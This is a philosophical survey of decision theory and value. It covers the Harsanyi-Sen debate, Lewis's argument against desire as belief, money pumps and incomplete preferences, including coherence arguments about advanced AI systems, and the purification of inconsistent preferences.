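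Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that a sum of utilities need not be a sum of well-being. As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, if "better for Ana" satisfies the axioms, her utilities must rank outcomes in the same order as her well-being does. But the axioms don't guarantee that the gaps between outcomes match, so one improvement could be twice as large as another in utility but not in well-being.

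Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, and compare two ways of dividing things between two people:

| | First person's well-being | Second person's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal division | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| More equal division | 9 | 4 | 13 | 5 |

A utilitarian prefers the unequal division. Harsanyi's formula, applied to these utilities, ranks the other one higher because it gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Both people conform to the axioms, yet we can't tell by adding up their utilities which division contains more good for them.

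Harsanyi never really answered this. He complained that Sen wanted people to add up utilities like utilitarians while refusing to call the result welfare, which he considered elaborate camouflage. Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a character defends her welfare numbers by saying that they "reflect my introspection on the subject". According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to respond.

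Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being was a definite quantity that utility could fail to measure. She suggests that before decision theory, people who talked about well-being had not settled how to compare the sizes of improvements, even within one life. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a precise meaning for a vague word, not confusing utility with something else.

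Broome offers a different defence. He suggests that one amount of good is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh them. If tea for certain is better for Ana than an even chance of coffee or water, then the possible loss from getting water instead of tea counts for more than the possible gain from getting coffee. On this view, the step from water to tea is larger than the step from tea to coffee, as the utilities imply. Broome admits that this argument is weak on its own, since the gamble may be worse just because it is a gamble. But Harsanyi's theorem implies that the same utilities also determine how one person's gain counts against another person's loss. If the same numbers apply both to gambles and to trade-offs between people, it is more plausible that they measure how good things are for people.

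Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse relies on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, though he doesn't think the proposal succeeds. There are arguments for measuring a single agent's good on the scale derived from her preferences among gambles, but the axioms of expected utility theory don't require it.

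### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Utility and good might be connected more directly. Perhaps a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If Ana is 70% sure that a walk would be good, her desire for it would then have a strength of 0.7, and the second and third readings would hardly differ. David Lewis called this view "Desire as Belief" and argued in two papers, from 1988 and 1996, that it cannot be right. He took it to be one way of denying Hume's claim that no belief requires a person to have any particular desire.

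Let A be the proposition that a café opens below Ana's flat. It might bring company or it might bring noise, so she isn't sure whether it would be good. Write V(A) for how much she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and G for the proposition that A is good. (Lewis at first ignores degrees of goodness.) His argument, in the simpler version of 1996, goes as follows:

1. Desire as Belief requires that V(A) = P(G), and this must remain true whatever Ana learns.
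2. If she learns that the café is opening, her belief in G becomes P(G | A), its probability given A. Her desire for A must then equal P(G | A).
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A. Critics call this assumption Invariance.
4. Therefore P(G | A) = P(G).

So whether the café opens and whether it would be good for it to open must be independent in Ana's mind. Suppose they are, and she gives each of the four possibilities the same probability:

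| | Opening would be good | Opening would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| The café opens | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The café doesn't open | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A neighbour on the planning committee now tells her that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out the bottom right cell, and the other three rise to 1/3 each. Her belief in G rises to 2/3, because two of the three remaining cells are in the "good" column. But the two cells in the row where the café opens are still equal, so P(G | A) is still 1/2. Her beliefs in A and G are no longer independent, although she has only updated them correctly. Desire as Belief implies that her desire for the café is now 2/3 and would fall to 1/2 if she learned that the café was opening, while Invariance implies that learning this wouldn't change her desire.

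Independence is an odd requirement because it implies that nothing can be evidence of its own goodness. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller imagines that John comes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and that his good mood makes the party a success. If we hear him at the door, we should become more confident that it is good that he came, which is incompatible with Independence.

The philosopher Graham Oddie called the argument "a massive problem for realism about value". Piller suspects that it proves too much. If no belief can require a desire, then even someone who thinks that the best option is whatever satisfies her own desires cannot be rationally required to want what she believes to be best. That would be a strange result for Lewis, who wanted to defend decision theory.

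### What the critics reject

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance. Lewis worked with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. News that we already expect is hardly news, so a proposition becomes less desirable in this sense as it becomes more likely. Suppose a life with the café would be worth 10 more to Ana than one without it. Setting the value of no news at 0, we get:

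| Chance that the café opens | Value of hearing that it opens | Value of hearing that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | −5 |
| 90% | 1 | −9 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −9.9 |

The values of the two pieces of news, weighted by their probabilities, always average 0. If Ana became certain that the café was opening, its opening would have a value of 0. Learning A therefore changes V(A), so the third step of Lewis's argument fails in the theory he was using. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi reached another negative result about the thesis in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), but according to Stefánsson and Bradley, their result also relies on Invariance.

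The gap between the two columns of news is 10 in every row, so Ana's view of which life would be better, and by how much, doesn't change as the café becomes more certain. The café does become less good, which may seem wrong, but Stefánsson and Bradley answer that only the zero point moves.

Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a completely specific possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so we can evaluate it without consulting our own opinions. He considered a possibility in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer. He would have to call it good, though he thought it extremely unlikely. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this defence requires possibilities that contain claims about their own goodness. They see no reason why someone who believes that a café would be good must accept such possibilities.

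They don't think the simple form of Desire as Belief works, though. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and almost certain that saving both would be good. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but the probability that it is good can't be twice as high, because the probability for saving Ann is already close to 1.

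Goodness therefore has to come in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. If Ana thinks the world with the café is equally likely to be good to degree 10 or degree 2, she should desire the café to degree 6. Broome thinks Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept this, because they disagree about what makes a world good, not about how to average.

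Other replies concern the word "good". Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis treats "A is good" as the same proposition before and after Ana hears from her neighbour. On some theories of ethics, what "good" picks out depends partly on the speaker's own state of mind, much as what "here" picks out depends on where the speaker is standing. When Ana learns something, "the café would be good" may then express a different proposition, and the clash in the table need not arise. Stefánsson and Bradley reach a similar view, because they find that Broome's proposal can stay true as people learn things only if the degrees of goodness shift in this way.

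Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it was too easy. If we may pick a new proposition each time Ana changes her mind, we can always find one whose probability matches her desire, but nothing makes it the proposition that the café is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy, and that some established ethical theories are committed to such shifts anyway. This answer helps people who already hold one of those theories, but is less reassuring to anyone who thinks "good" means the same for everybody at all times.

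Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, objects to the table itself. He argues that if Desire as Belief is true, Ana's confidence that the café would be good is the same as her confidence that something good will happen, given that the café opens. That is already a conditional probability, so learning A cannot change it, and G shouldn't have its own column. However, Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can always have a probability equal to a conditional one. Campbell replies that appealing to this result would be a different argument, and a controversial one.

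The simple equation looks hard to save, but Lewis's argument doesn't prevent desire from following judgements about good in the way Broome suggests. However, we can't simply read how good things are from utilities, because Broome's formula sets desire equal to expected goodness, and so assumes neutrality about risks to good. Stefánsson and Bradley can derive the formula from Jeffrey's theory because they define a world's degree of goodness as its desirability. If Dana measured good in pounds, her desire for a gamble would not match its expected goodness, and the formula would fit her only if she changed her scale or her attitude to risk.

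### Honouring a value instead of promoting it

So far, we have assumed that a person who thinks something is good wants more of it, but some values don't seem to work this way. Suppose Ana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. If she broke her promise and covered a shift at work, five colleagues could keep promises they would otherwise break. Ana thinks keeping promises matters a great deal, and she helps her friend. Philosophers say that she honours the value of keeping promises, whereas someone who covered the shift so that the colleagues could keep their promises would be promoting it.

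A utility function that subtracts 1 for every broken promise misrepresents Ana's preferences, because it gives −1 for covering the shift and −5 for helping her friend. But decision theory doesn't require outcomes to leave out who does what. We can describe them from Ana's point of view and count a promise she breaks as worse than one somebody else breaks. Philosophers call such outcomes agent-relative.

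This may not go far enough. Suppose Ana could avoid breaking five promises of her own next month by breaking one today, and she still refuses. Then the function also has to distinguish between now and later. In the table, each cell gives the utility of breaking one promise today, followed by the utility of keeping it:

| How the function counts broken promises | Five colleagues would break theirs | Ana would break five later |
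|---|---|---|
| All count 1 | −1 or −5: she breaks it | −1 or −5: she breaks it |
| Ana's count 10, others' count 1 | −10 or −5: she keeps it | −10 or −50: she breaks it |
| Ana's today counts 100, her later ones 10, others' 1 | −100 or −5: she keeps it | −100 or −50: she keeps it |

A suitable function therefore exists for each pattern of choice. Piller accepts a general version of this idea in a footnote. He suggests that theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results could count as theories about what makes an option good, and would differ from other such theories only in their account of what makes it good. A separate dispute concerns how far we may redescribe outcomes before the theory stops ruling anything out.

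This method can't represent an absolute refusal to break a promise. With the weights in the last row, Ana would break her promise today if more than a hundred colleagues' promises depended on it. We can prevent this by capping the total weight of other people's broken promises, but she would still accept some small chance of breaking her own promise to ensure that they keep theirs. If she refuses any such chance, however small, she violates the Continuity axiom, and no expected utility function with ordinary numbers represents her. Few people who honour promises go this far. Anyone who promises to meet a friend and then stops to give a stranger directions has accepted a small risk of not turning up.

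Even when a utility function fits Ana's choices, it doesn't show what she thinks is good. She may agree that five broken promises are worse than one, and be pleased to hear that a stranger in the same position had covered the shift, but not think that this settles what she should do. This is not a problem for the first reading of utility, because the function only has to summarise her choices. To keep the third reading, we would have to say that helping her friend leads to an outcome that is better relative to Ana, though not better from everyone's point of view. Critics doubt that "better relative to Ana" means anything more than that she has reason to choose it.

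### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson objects to the idea of a single scale of value. We respond to what we value with love, respect, admiration, awe and affection as well as desire. She holds that goods differ in how we should value them, not only in how much. Suppose Ana would pay up to 400 pounds to keep her washing machine and up to 400 to keep a letter from her late grandmother. She ranks the two equally. But if the machine broke and the shop gave her an identical one, she would have lost nothing she cared about, whereas an identical copy of the letter would be a poor substitute.

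Anderson adds that some ways of valuing depend on other people. Ana can honour a retiring colleague by giving a speech only because the people around her understand a speech as an honour. Without that shared custom, the same speech would puzzle them, however strongly she felt. If Anderson is right, we can't understand this kind of valuing as a private quantity of desire, since shared norms are part of what makes the speech an honour.

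Her view also explains why Ana keeps her promise. Ana owes something to a particular friend, and breaking the promise would fail to treat him with the respect she thinks he deserves. She isn't trying to produce as much promise-keeping as possible, or even to keep her own record clean. The fact that five other people would be better able to respect their families doesn't change what she owes her friend.

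A defender of utility functions can include all of this in the outcomes. "Ana treats her friend with respect" and "Ana loses the original letter" can each have a utility. The outcomes can also include customs, so that giving a speech counts as an honour in one place but not in another. This answers the claim that no utility function could represent such a person, provided that her preferences meet the axioms.

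It doesn't affect Anderson's claim about what valuing is. Ana's neighbour might make the same choices about promises as she does, in every situation, because he can't bear to think of himself as a man who breaks his word. The same utility function would represent both people's choices. But if their friends moved away and released them from their promises, Ana would miss her friend, while the neighbour would be relieved that his record was safe.

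## Whether a rational agent must have a utility function

One utility function can represent both Ana and her neighbour because their preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Many people's preferences violate these axioms. Some people have gaps in their rankings, and a few may rank options in a circle. According to a popular argument, such people are making a mistake by their own standards, because they can end up with less of what they want than they could have had.

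AI researchers call this the coherence argument, where "coherent" means satisfying the axioms, and they use it to predict how advanced AI systems will choose. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out roughly as follows. If an agent doesn't choose as if it were maximising expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that will certainly leave it worse off. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent, and competent systems don't accept such trades. So advanced systems will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Philosophers have used similar arguments to argue instead that rationality requires everyone to satisfy the axioms.

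### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, and would pay a penny to act on any of these preferences. She starts with a cup of tea, and a trader makes her three offers:

| Offer | Ana's drink if she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee for her tea | Coffee | 1p |
| Juice for her coffee | Juice | 2p |
| Tea for her juice | Tea | 3p |

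Ana has the tea she started with and 3p less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, because the trader can keep repeating it. After a hundred rounds, she would be £3 poorer.

If Ana knows that these three offers are the only ones coming, she can escape. She can see that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with tea and 3p poorer. She would rather have coffee, so she pays a penny for it and stops.

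A different arrangement catches her even if she plans ahead:

1. Ana can pay a penny for coffee and stop, or go on.
2. If she goes on, she can take free tea and stop, or go on again.
3. If she goes on again, she can have either juice or coffee for nothing.

At the third step she would take the juice. At the second step she is therefore choosing between tea and juice, and she would take the tea. So at the first step she is choosing between free tea and coffee for a penny, and she pays the penny. But she could have had free coffee by going on twice.

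She could resolve in advance to go on twice and take the coffee, but at the last step she would have to turn down juice, which she prefers. With this cycle, Ana must either pay for something she could have had free or act against one of her preferences.

### What the theorems assume

A cycle is only one way to violate the axioms, and the coherence argument needs to cover every violation. Its supporters often say that there are theorems showing that it does. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied that no such theorem exists. He calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. None of the theorems people cite implies that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

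Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with utility functions, and neither is about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But these arguments restrict only people's beliefs, not their preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a rational agent must have a utility function. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. According to the theorem, no other policy dominates an agent's policy if and only if the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities above zero to every possible circumstance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they have to be.

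This leaves money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how an agent makes decisions. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson used them to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. As Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume that preferences are complete, so his defense of the four axioms relies heavily on his argument for Completeness.

### Trading with gaps

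We can usually tell a gap in someone's preferences from indifference by making one option slightly better. Thornley compares a choice between two pots of ten dollars with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent between the pots will prefer one if we add a dollar to it. But someone choosing between the egg and the album may still have no preference after we add a dollar to the egg, in which case she has a gap.

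Suppose Ana has a gap of this kind between learning the cello and learning Portuguese, and can choose between three things:

- A+: a year of cello lessons and 20 pounds
- A: a year of cello lessons
- B: a year of Portuguese lessons.

She prefers A+ to A, but doesn't rank B against either of them. If she has A+, she may agree to swap it for B, since she doesn't think B is worse. She may then agree to swap B for A for the same reason. If she makes both swaps, she has given up 20 pounds for nothing.

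Ana's preferences allow these trades but don't require them. Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps in her preferences could follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once Ana has given up A+ for B, she refuses A. She keeps the Portuguese lessons, and since she doesn't prefer A to B, she isn't acting against any preference.

Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can plan ahead. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. She won't go on if both Y and Z are worse than X. If she goes on and Y is worse than X, the rule tells her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both Y and Z would be worse than X,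 and she would not have gone on.

The rule needs an exception for new information. Suppose Ana turns down 20 pounds in favour of a ticket with an even chance of winning 100, and the ticket loses. If someone now offers her 19 pounds for the losing ticket, she must refuse under the rule, because 19 pounds is worse than the 20 she turned down. When a commenter described a case like this, Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only if the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

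Ana also has to plan ahead. Suppose she starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for A+. If she traded only for things she preferred, she would refuse B and miss the 20 pounds. Thornley's rule, which depends only on past options, wouldn't prevent this. Before the first offer, she needs to compare her possible plans, reject any whose outcome is worse than another's, and stick to one of the rest. She could then end up with either B or A+, but not A.

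Gustafsson would not accept the rule, because he thinks the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get. By the time someone offers Ana A for B, she can no longer have A+, so he thinks it can't be irrational for her to accept. But it is irrational to make both trades, so the first must have been the mistake. From this he derives a general duty to avoid such situations, and he uses that duty to build a money pump in which gaps in an agent's preferences force her to lose.

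Ana's rule guides her only when her preferences don't settle the choice, so it never makes her take an option she likes less. That distinguishes it from the kind of reliance on the past that we often criticise, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive, even though she would rather leave. The rule is also much like the plans that Bratman thinks coordinate a person's actions over time. If Ana can reasonably practise the cello in March because of a decision she made in January, she can reasonably take into account that she gave up 20 pounds.

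### Replies from the critics

Many readers objected to Thornley's title. Some said that theorems about coherence obviously exist, and that nobody had claimed they prove every advanced system will maximise expected utility. A system, they said, might violate an axiom only in a trivial case that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was rejecting the weaker claim that every agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

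Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that an agent who follows the rule will look more and more as if it had complete preferences. Its preferences still have gaps, and it remembers what it has turned down, but an observer sees only consistent choices. Thornley accepts that this could happen after enough varied decisions, though it might take a very long time. For example, once Ana has turned down Portuguese lessons for the cello, she won't accept Portuguese lessons that cost her 20 pounds. But she may still be unable to rank the cello against free Portuguese lessons, or against free lessons plus 20 pounds.

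Yudkowsky replied that an agent can also follow a dominated strategy by passing up free money. John Wentworth and a co-author, in *Why Not Subagents?*, give an example. John and David are sharing a pizza and get several chances to swap it for one with another topping. They accept a swap only if both of them like the new topping better. These are their utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
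| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. If they have mushroom, John vetoes switching to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes switching to pepperoni. They can do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto. Suppose they set the odds so that they end up with mushroom 10% less often and pepperoni 10% more often, while the chance of anchovy stays the same. Each then gains 0.1 in expected utility.

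Wentworth and his co-author conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. Wentworth had previously argued that such agents could do perfectly well without a utility function. He and his co-author acknowledge weaknesses in their example, which assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade.

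Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls a "myopic veto rule". If John and David knew that they would later be offered pepperoni, they could accept anchovy as a step towards it without deciding which of the two was better.

When the offers are unpredictable, though, a good plan will usually have to settle how much weight to give John's tastes relative to David's. In the discussion of Thornley's post, someone suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences might behave as if it randomly picked a utility function that fitted those preferences before each series of choices. Thornley thought this sounded right. If so, we couldn't distinguish such an agent from an expected utility maximiser by watching a single series of choices. We might be able to by watching several, because the agent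 could weigh John's and David's tastes differently each time.

Bales is more sympathetic to the money pump for Completeness, and suspects that it works if we only want to model how AI systems behave. But he argues that nobody has found a true money pump for Continuity. An agent that violates Continuity might refuse to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small, for the sake of a modest gain. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk or a 0.001% risk. Each payment makes the agent a little safer, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its caution may seem excessive.

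Bales also doubts that advanced systems will avoid every money pump, since doing so may not be worth the effort. Company boards vote much as the hiring committee did and can produce the same kind of cycle, yet companies survive in highly competitive markets. A money pump does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences and can exploit them. A swindler could lie instead, which also works on people whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

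Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. Choosing exactly as expected utility theory requires can take an impossible amount of calculation if an agent describes the world in fine detail. And an agent with cyclic preferences may not want to lose them. Suppose an AI system shares Ana's circular taste in drinks and is designing a successor that will prefer coffee to juice. The successor will sometimes pay to get coffee instead of juice, and the original system would regard this as paying for something worse, because it prefers juice.

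Bales concludes that money pumps may push AI systems towards choosing roughly as if they maximised expected utility, especially in common situations and where someone is likely to exploit them. This seems a fair assessment, because an agent has reason to drop preferences that are making it lose something, but most violations of the axioms may never lead to a loss.

### A utility function for everything

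The coherence argument assumes that having a utility function is an achievement. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that, as far as behaviour goes, it isn't. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his point with a creature called Alex that just twitches on the ground. Write h for everything that has happened so far, and let

u(h, act) = 1 if the act is what Alex does after h, and 0 otherwise.

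Alex maximises this function perfectly, and anything else would perfectly maximise a function written for it in the same way. We therefore learn nothing about what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function.

Even the behavior of an agent caught in a money pump fits some utility function. Bales imagines an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We could say that it wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple, and paid a fair price for each. Grace points out that people pay airlines to fly them to Paris and then pay again to fly home, and they don't feel cheated.

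Grace replies that an assumption can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out the others. Grace also argues that an agent can have preferences that its behaviour doesn't fulfil, even if we can invent a function that the behaviour maximises. For example, if Alex twitches but doesn't want to, and can notice this and change, it will probably stop.

In a more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week, 1 dollar more than at first, and gets nothing extra he can use, because the classes are in the morning. The program might have wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it wants him to have a good membership and to keep his money, it has a reason to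 change how it shops.

Similarly, two parked cars can look the same when the couple in one is enjoying the view and the couple in the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We should expect the second car to move when the argument ends. Grace thinks that agents that resolve such conflicts usually end up with a more consistent version of what they already wanted. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing a particular sequence of swaps for its own sake. The pressure to change can come from the agent itself, its designers or competition.

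Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. In hundreds of thousands of years it hasn't made people coherent, and many people still violate Independence in well-known puzzles about gambling.

This reply suits mentalists but is harder for a revealed preference theorist to use. Including hypothetical choices doesn't help, because the function for Alex already covers what Alex would do after every possible history. The theorist has to limit what preferences can be about, as MacDermott and colleagues did with goals. Interpretationists have a reason to set such a limit, since a function we can write down only after learning everything Alex would do can't help us predict any of it.

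### When two options are the same

Ana's preferences among drinks are circular only if the coffee she gets for her tea counts as the same option as the coffee she gives up for juice. In his exchange with the critics, Thornley describes an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is losing money for nothing and has a reason to stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants.

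The dispute about gaps depends in the same way on how we describe the options. After Ana gives up A+ for B, under her rule she keeps B when someone offers her A. If we describe the options only as cello lessons and Portuguese lessons, she has no ranking of them. If the descriptions include what she has already turned down, we can say that she ranks "Portuguese lessons after giving up 20 pounds" above "cello lessons after giving up 20 pounds", and the gap disappears. Any agent will have a utility function if we describe the options in enough detail, but if our descriptions are very simple, we will find incoherence in people who are behaving sensibly.

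Sen's polite dinner guest is one such person. In a version of the story from 1993, he takes nothing when only one apple is left in the bowl, but would take one if there were two. Economists call this menu dependence, because how he ranks an apple against nothing depends on what else is on offer. Sen used such cases to argue that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing what he is trying to do.

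We can give the guest an ordinary ranking by treating the last apple as a different option from one of several apples. The guest then ranks one of several apples first, nothing second and the last apple third. But if we may always divide options in this way, we can also excuse Ana's cycle by saying that coffee is a different option when the alternative is juice.

Broome proposed that we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest can reasonably mind taking the last apple, because it would leave nothing for anyone else. Ana has no such reason to care whether her coffee replaced tea or could have been swapped for juice, so the coffee is the same outcome in both cases, and her preferences really are circular.

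Some cases are harder to judge. Broome imagines a man called Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountain climbing, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. If it is reasonable to care about this, staying at home instead of climbing is a different outcome from staying at home instead of going to Rome, and Maurice's preferences are transitive. Otherwise, they form a cycle. Whether someone finds Maurice consistent may therefore depend on whether they think courage is important or think he is just being vain.

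Broome's proposal concedes that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves. Many followers of Hume think instead that reason can't criticise what a person wants but does require her preferences to be consistent with each other. Broome argued that the consistency requirement has no force unless reason also rules out some preferences. If reason allowed a preference between any two outcomes, however trivial the difference between them, we could always redescribe a person's options so that her preferences satisfied Transitivity, and the axiom would rule nothing out.

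Someone who wants to avoid appealing to reason could distinguish options by what the agent actually cares about. On this view, Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ simply because he minds one more than the other. But we can't discover this by offering him a choice between them, because one is available only when the alternative is Rome and the other only when the alternative is climbing. A mentalist could ask him how he would feel about each. A revealed preference theorist would need to know what matters to Maurice before she could say what his choices are, which is the problem Beck raised for Thoma.

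The two approaches disagree about agents with strange concerns. Suppose a robot cares about the order in which it handles drinks, and willingly pays 3p to go from tea to coffee to juice and back to tea. Broome would count its preferences as circular and irrational, on the grounds that there is no good reason to care about the order. But the trader who takes the 3p hasn't cheated the robot, just as an airline doesn't cheat a passenger who buys a return ticket for a weekend in Paris. The robot has no incentive to change its preferences, so an engineer who expected it to do so would be wrong.

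## Separating values from mistakes and means

A robot that pays to travel in a circle may be pursuing an unusual goal or pursuing an ordinary one badly. The same problem arises when people's choices conflict. If someone ranks two things one way in the morning and the opposite way in the afternoon, she may have made a mistake, but we can't tell from her choices whether she made it in the morning or the afternoon.

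### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students about six pairs of bets. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot with almost the same average payout. One pair looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
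| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Suppose one of them, Ed, chooses the safe bet but would sell it for $4 and the long shot for $6. If his prices show what the bets are worth to him, the long shot is worth more, yet he turned it down. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people look mainly at the chance of winning when they choose. When they name a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough. This explains both of Ed's answers, but it doesn't show which bet he really prefers.

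In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott let some people play for real money, to test whether people had been careless because the earlier bets were imaginary. When those playing for money chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot about 70% of the time, compared with 56% among people who played for nothing.

Real money does change other valuations. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 experiments that compared what people said a thing was worth to them with what they did when they had to pay. On average, people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three. A few very large overstatements may account for much of that average, since a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of stated to actual value of only 1.35.

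This is consistent with theories of preference that count hypothetical choices, because people's survey answers are only predictions of what they would choose, and those predictions may be wrong.

But real choices can conflict too. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment in which students valued coffee mugs. Some chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Others were given a mug and said whether they would sell it for each of those amounts. Everyone faced the same options, since they could leave with either a mug or the money. Yet the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers, perhaps because giving up a mug feels worse than failing to get one. Being told that a mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too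 high or $3.12 too low.

### Purifying preferences

If a person's choices all came from one stable ranking, we could work out that ranking by asking enough questions. *Preference Identification* (2018) gives conditions under which a finite experiment can approximate such a ranking as closely as we like. Many behavioural economists think that people have such a ranking, but that inattention, weak willpower and other failings keep their choices from always following it. They try to reconstruct what a person would choose without these failings. Hausman, who treats preferences as total rankings, calls this "preference purification" and endorses it as a way of measuring welfare.

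Sometimes it is easy to tell mistakes from values. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume they want to pay less, so we know which choices are mistakes.

In other cases, no fact like a price shows which choice is the mistake. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of day when they choose is a bad reason to want a different snack next week. But a worker may be underestimating how hungry she will be when she picks an apple after lunch, or overestimating it when she picks a Mars bar in the late afternoon.

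Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become choices. Economists have explained the distortions in detail, but not how the inner agent came to have its preferences. There is no obvious reason to expect slow, reflective thinking, which some may identify with the inner agent, to produce a consistent ranking by itself. It evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

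Their main example is a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter. If Joe had unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, he would know exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts settled which was better, he would choose it wherever it was placed. But they might leave the cake and the fruit unranked, and then he could still take whichever was at the front without making any error of reasoning. Improving his mind wouldn't uncover a hidden preference.

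Economists have also purified preferences statistically. The Allais paradox, which is one of the best-known violations of Independence, shows how this works. In the version that Infante and colleagues discuss, people make two choices:

1. $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
2. An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

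Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. If winning nothing has utility 0, $2,500,000 has utility 1 and $500,000 has utility a, the first choice requires a > 0.1 + 0.89a, so 0.11a > 0.1. The second requires 0.1 > 0.11a, so no value of a satisfies both.

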